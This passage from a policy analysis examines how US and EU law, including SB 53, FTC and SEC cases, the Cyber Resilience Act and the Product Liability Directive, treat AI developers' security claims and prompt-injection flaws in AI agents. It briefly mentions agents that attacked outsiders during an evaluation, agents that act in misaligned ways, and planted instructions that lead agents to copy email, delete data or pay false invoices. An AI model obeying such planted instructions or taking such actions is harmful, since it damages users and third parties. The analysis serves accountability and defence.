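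Since December 2023, listed American companies have also had to report security incidents to investors promptly, but only if the incidents are material to investors. The theft of 20,000 Instagram accounts could badly harm some of the owners and still be too small to affect the value of Meta's shares.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the most powerful models, or about how the developers manage that risk. It probably doesn't cover most thefts of data. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

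The difficulty is the definition of catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight.

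The Instagram takeovers would have had to cost about $50,000 per account to reach $1 billion. A breach of Muse that affected 10 million people would reach it at $100 each, so a breach of an agent with enough users could in principle cross the threshold. The attorney general would still have to show that the loss counted as damage to property, which is doubtful for a copied email. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An attack like NebuSec's, which exploited a browser and an operating system, might fall under that exclusion.

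SB 53 bars false claims about catastrophic risk, so a false claim about prompt injection would break the rule only if it also concerned such a risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the objection that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits how far they can avoid it by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of such risks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It doesn't require executives to mention those assessments in interviews or launch posts.

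### Lawsuits over AI agents

No FTC case over prompt injection seems to be public. The lawsuits that drew attention in 2026 concern what OpenAI's agents did to outsiders. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on one in September. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made an attack by its agents foreseeable. That attack happened during an evaluation, so the suit isn't about a promise made to a product's users.

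The legal basis for a customer's claim is unsettled. The law firm Foley & Lardner thinks that failing to test a model against prompt injection could count as negligence, fall under product liability or require a new law. In a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. The companies' own warnings would help show this, because a developer that has published a list of known issues can hardly call them unforeseeable.

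A customer might also have trouble proving who was responsible. At a conference in September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested liability lies with whoever builds or instructs them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for something the tool did unexpectedly, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

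### What investors read

Anthropic described its products in much darker terms when it sold shares to the public. Its October 2026 filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta first sold shares (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

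Some of these warnings are about products whose safety Anthropic was promoting. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that agents' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" through errors, misaligned behaviour or security flaws. An agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. In August, the company had told Claude Code's users that letting a classifier approve the agent's actions matched or outperformed manual review. Both statements can be true, because automatic approval can be better than a tired human and still fail. But a customer who read only the August headline would have been less worried about the risks than an investor who read the prospectus.

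Anthropic's help page tells users of Cowork that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. Investors, however, learned that customers might sue over what agents do, and that the limits on liability in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". They also learned that nobody yet knows whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

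In September Anthropic was also promoting a new system for business customers. It promised that the system would keep none of their data while still monitoring automatically for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). In the share offering, Anthropic warned that AI could progress beyond the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

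Meta's statements to shareholders and to the public differ in a similar way. For years, Meta has warned shareholders in its annual reports that hackers may get at users' data and that its protections can't provide absolute security. When it launched Muse, it promised the public protections that no other agent had. The warning to shareholders is much less specific than that promise, so someone choosing an agent would learn little from it about Sentinel or shared chats.

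Offering documents and launch posts differ because companies have different incentives when writing them. American law lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue the company if the offering documents were materially false or incomplete, and the buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Investors can't later accuse the company of hiding a danger it listed. A launch post is meant to win customers, and a caveat in it may send some of them to a competitor.

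Long lists of risks are also routine, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning that agents may have security flaws doesn't prove that the company knew of a particular one, and when a company warns of almost everything, readers can't easily tell which dangers are likely.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, paid $100 million to settle an SEC case. The SEC alleged that for two years Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that a developer had done so. The same reasoning could apply if an AI company's staff confirmed that its agents had caused a serious data leak, and the company then warned investors that such leaks might happen.

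### An exploited flaw under European law

Two new European Union laws depend much less on what a company advertised. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, including the cloud services that a product needs to function. It would normally cover an assistant installed as an app, but might not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

Suppose criminals start using a flaw in such an assistant to steal customers' email. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has set deadlines for the maker:

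1. Within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, it must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it must describe the flaw and the attacks in general terms, and explain what it has done and what users can do.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy, it must send a final report on the flaw's severity and effects.

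The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. These duties apply to products that were already on sale.

The deadlines start only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't count, so the makers of Copilot, Superhuman and Rovo would not have had to report most of the flaws researchers found in those products. If a theft leaves no obvious trace, the deadlines don't start until the maker finds evidence of it, so a careless maker has little reason to search its own records.

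The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The products companies sell must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and have secure default settings, and companies must have a process for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

If Anthropic had launched Cowork under these rules, a regulator could have asked why it still had a leak that Rehberger had reported in another product eleven weeks earlier. It is harder to say whether a language model's general tendency to follow planted instructions is itself a known exploitable vulnerability. If it is, companies could hardly sell an email agent in Europe. The Act bases its requirements on an assessment of each product's risks, so regulators are more likely to accept the tendency and ask whether the maker limited the damage it can do. They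 might then treat a product that leaves a route open for stealing data quite differently from one whose model sometimes makes mistakes.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can consider security requirements when they decide whether a product was defective. The maker can't escape liability through its terms of service or because a hacker also contributed to the harm.

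The directive also helps with the problem that the maker usually holds the records. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the law compensates only certain kinds of damage, and the commonest harm from prompt injection isn't one of them:

| What criminals do through the assistant | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
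|---|---|---|
| Copy someone's private email | The maker must report the attacks | A loss of privacy alone doesn't qualify |
| Delete a family's photographs | The maker must report the attacks | The family can claim for the lost data |
| Delete a company's records | The maker must report the attacks | Data used for work doesn't qualify |
| Trick the agent into paying a false invoice | The maker must report the attacks | A purely financial loss doesn't qualify |

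Someone whose email was copied might still claim compensation under the EU's data protection law, which covers distress as well as financial loss. The claim would require a breach of data protection rules, such as a failure to take appropriate security measures.

### Do the rules affect releases, or only wording?

American deception law mostly affects how companies word their security claims. A company can lower its risk by fixing the product, but deleting the specific claim is usually cheaper. Meta's detailed post about Muse let outsiders test the company's promises, whereas a competitor that wrote only "we take your security seriously" would have given a regulator almost nothing to disprove. If courts follow the SolarWinds ruling closely, they may discourage the specific statements that are most useful to customers.

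The FTC can go further with its power over unfair practices. It required Nomad to change how it developed software, but the order came more than three years after the theft and included no fine. A company deciding whether to launch next month would probably give little weight to such a distant and uncertain consequence, especially if other people would bear most of the losses.

Reporting rules can sometimes change how companies behave. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures. Investors can compare tonnes of carbon dioxide, but companies have no equally standard measure of how easily their AI agents leak data. Voluntary reporting is also limited. The same study estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000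 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risks in their public documents in early 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the rule most likely to affect a launch, because from December 2027 it will forbid companies from selling a product with an exploitable flaw they know about. For a company with worldwide sales of €200 billion, the maximum fine would be €5 billion, far more than closing one leak would normally cost. The Act's effect will depend on whether regulators impose fines near the maximum, and on how they decide what a large company "knew" when the flaw was reported to a different team. The Act also requires regular testing, which makes it harder for companies to benefit from not looking for flaws.

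A company that expects trouble with European regulators could also respond by selling its agent in the United States first and holding off in Europe. Meta launched Muse only in the United States. A delay would spare European customers the early flaws, but the product's first users would be no safer.
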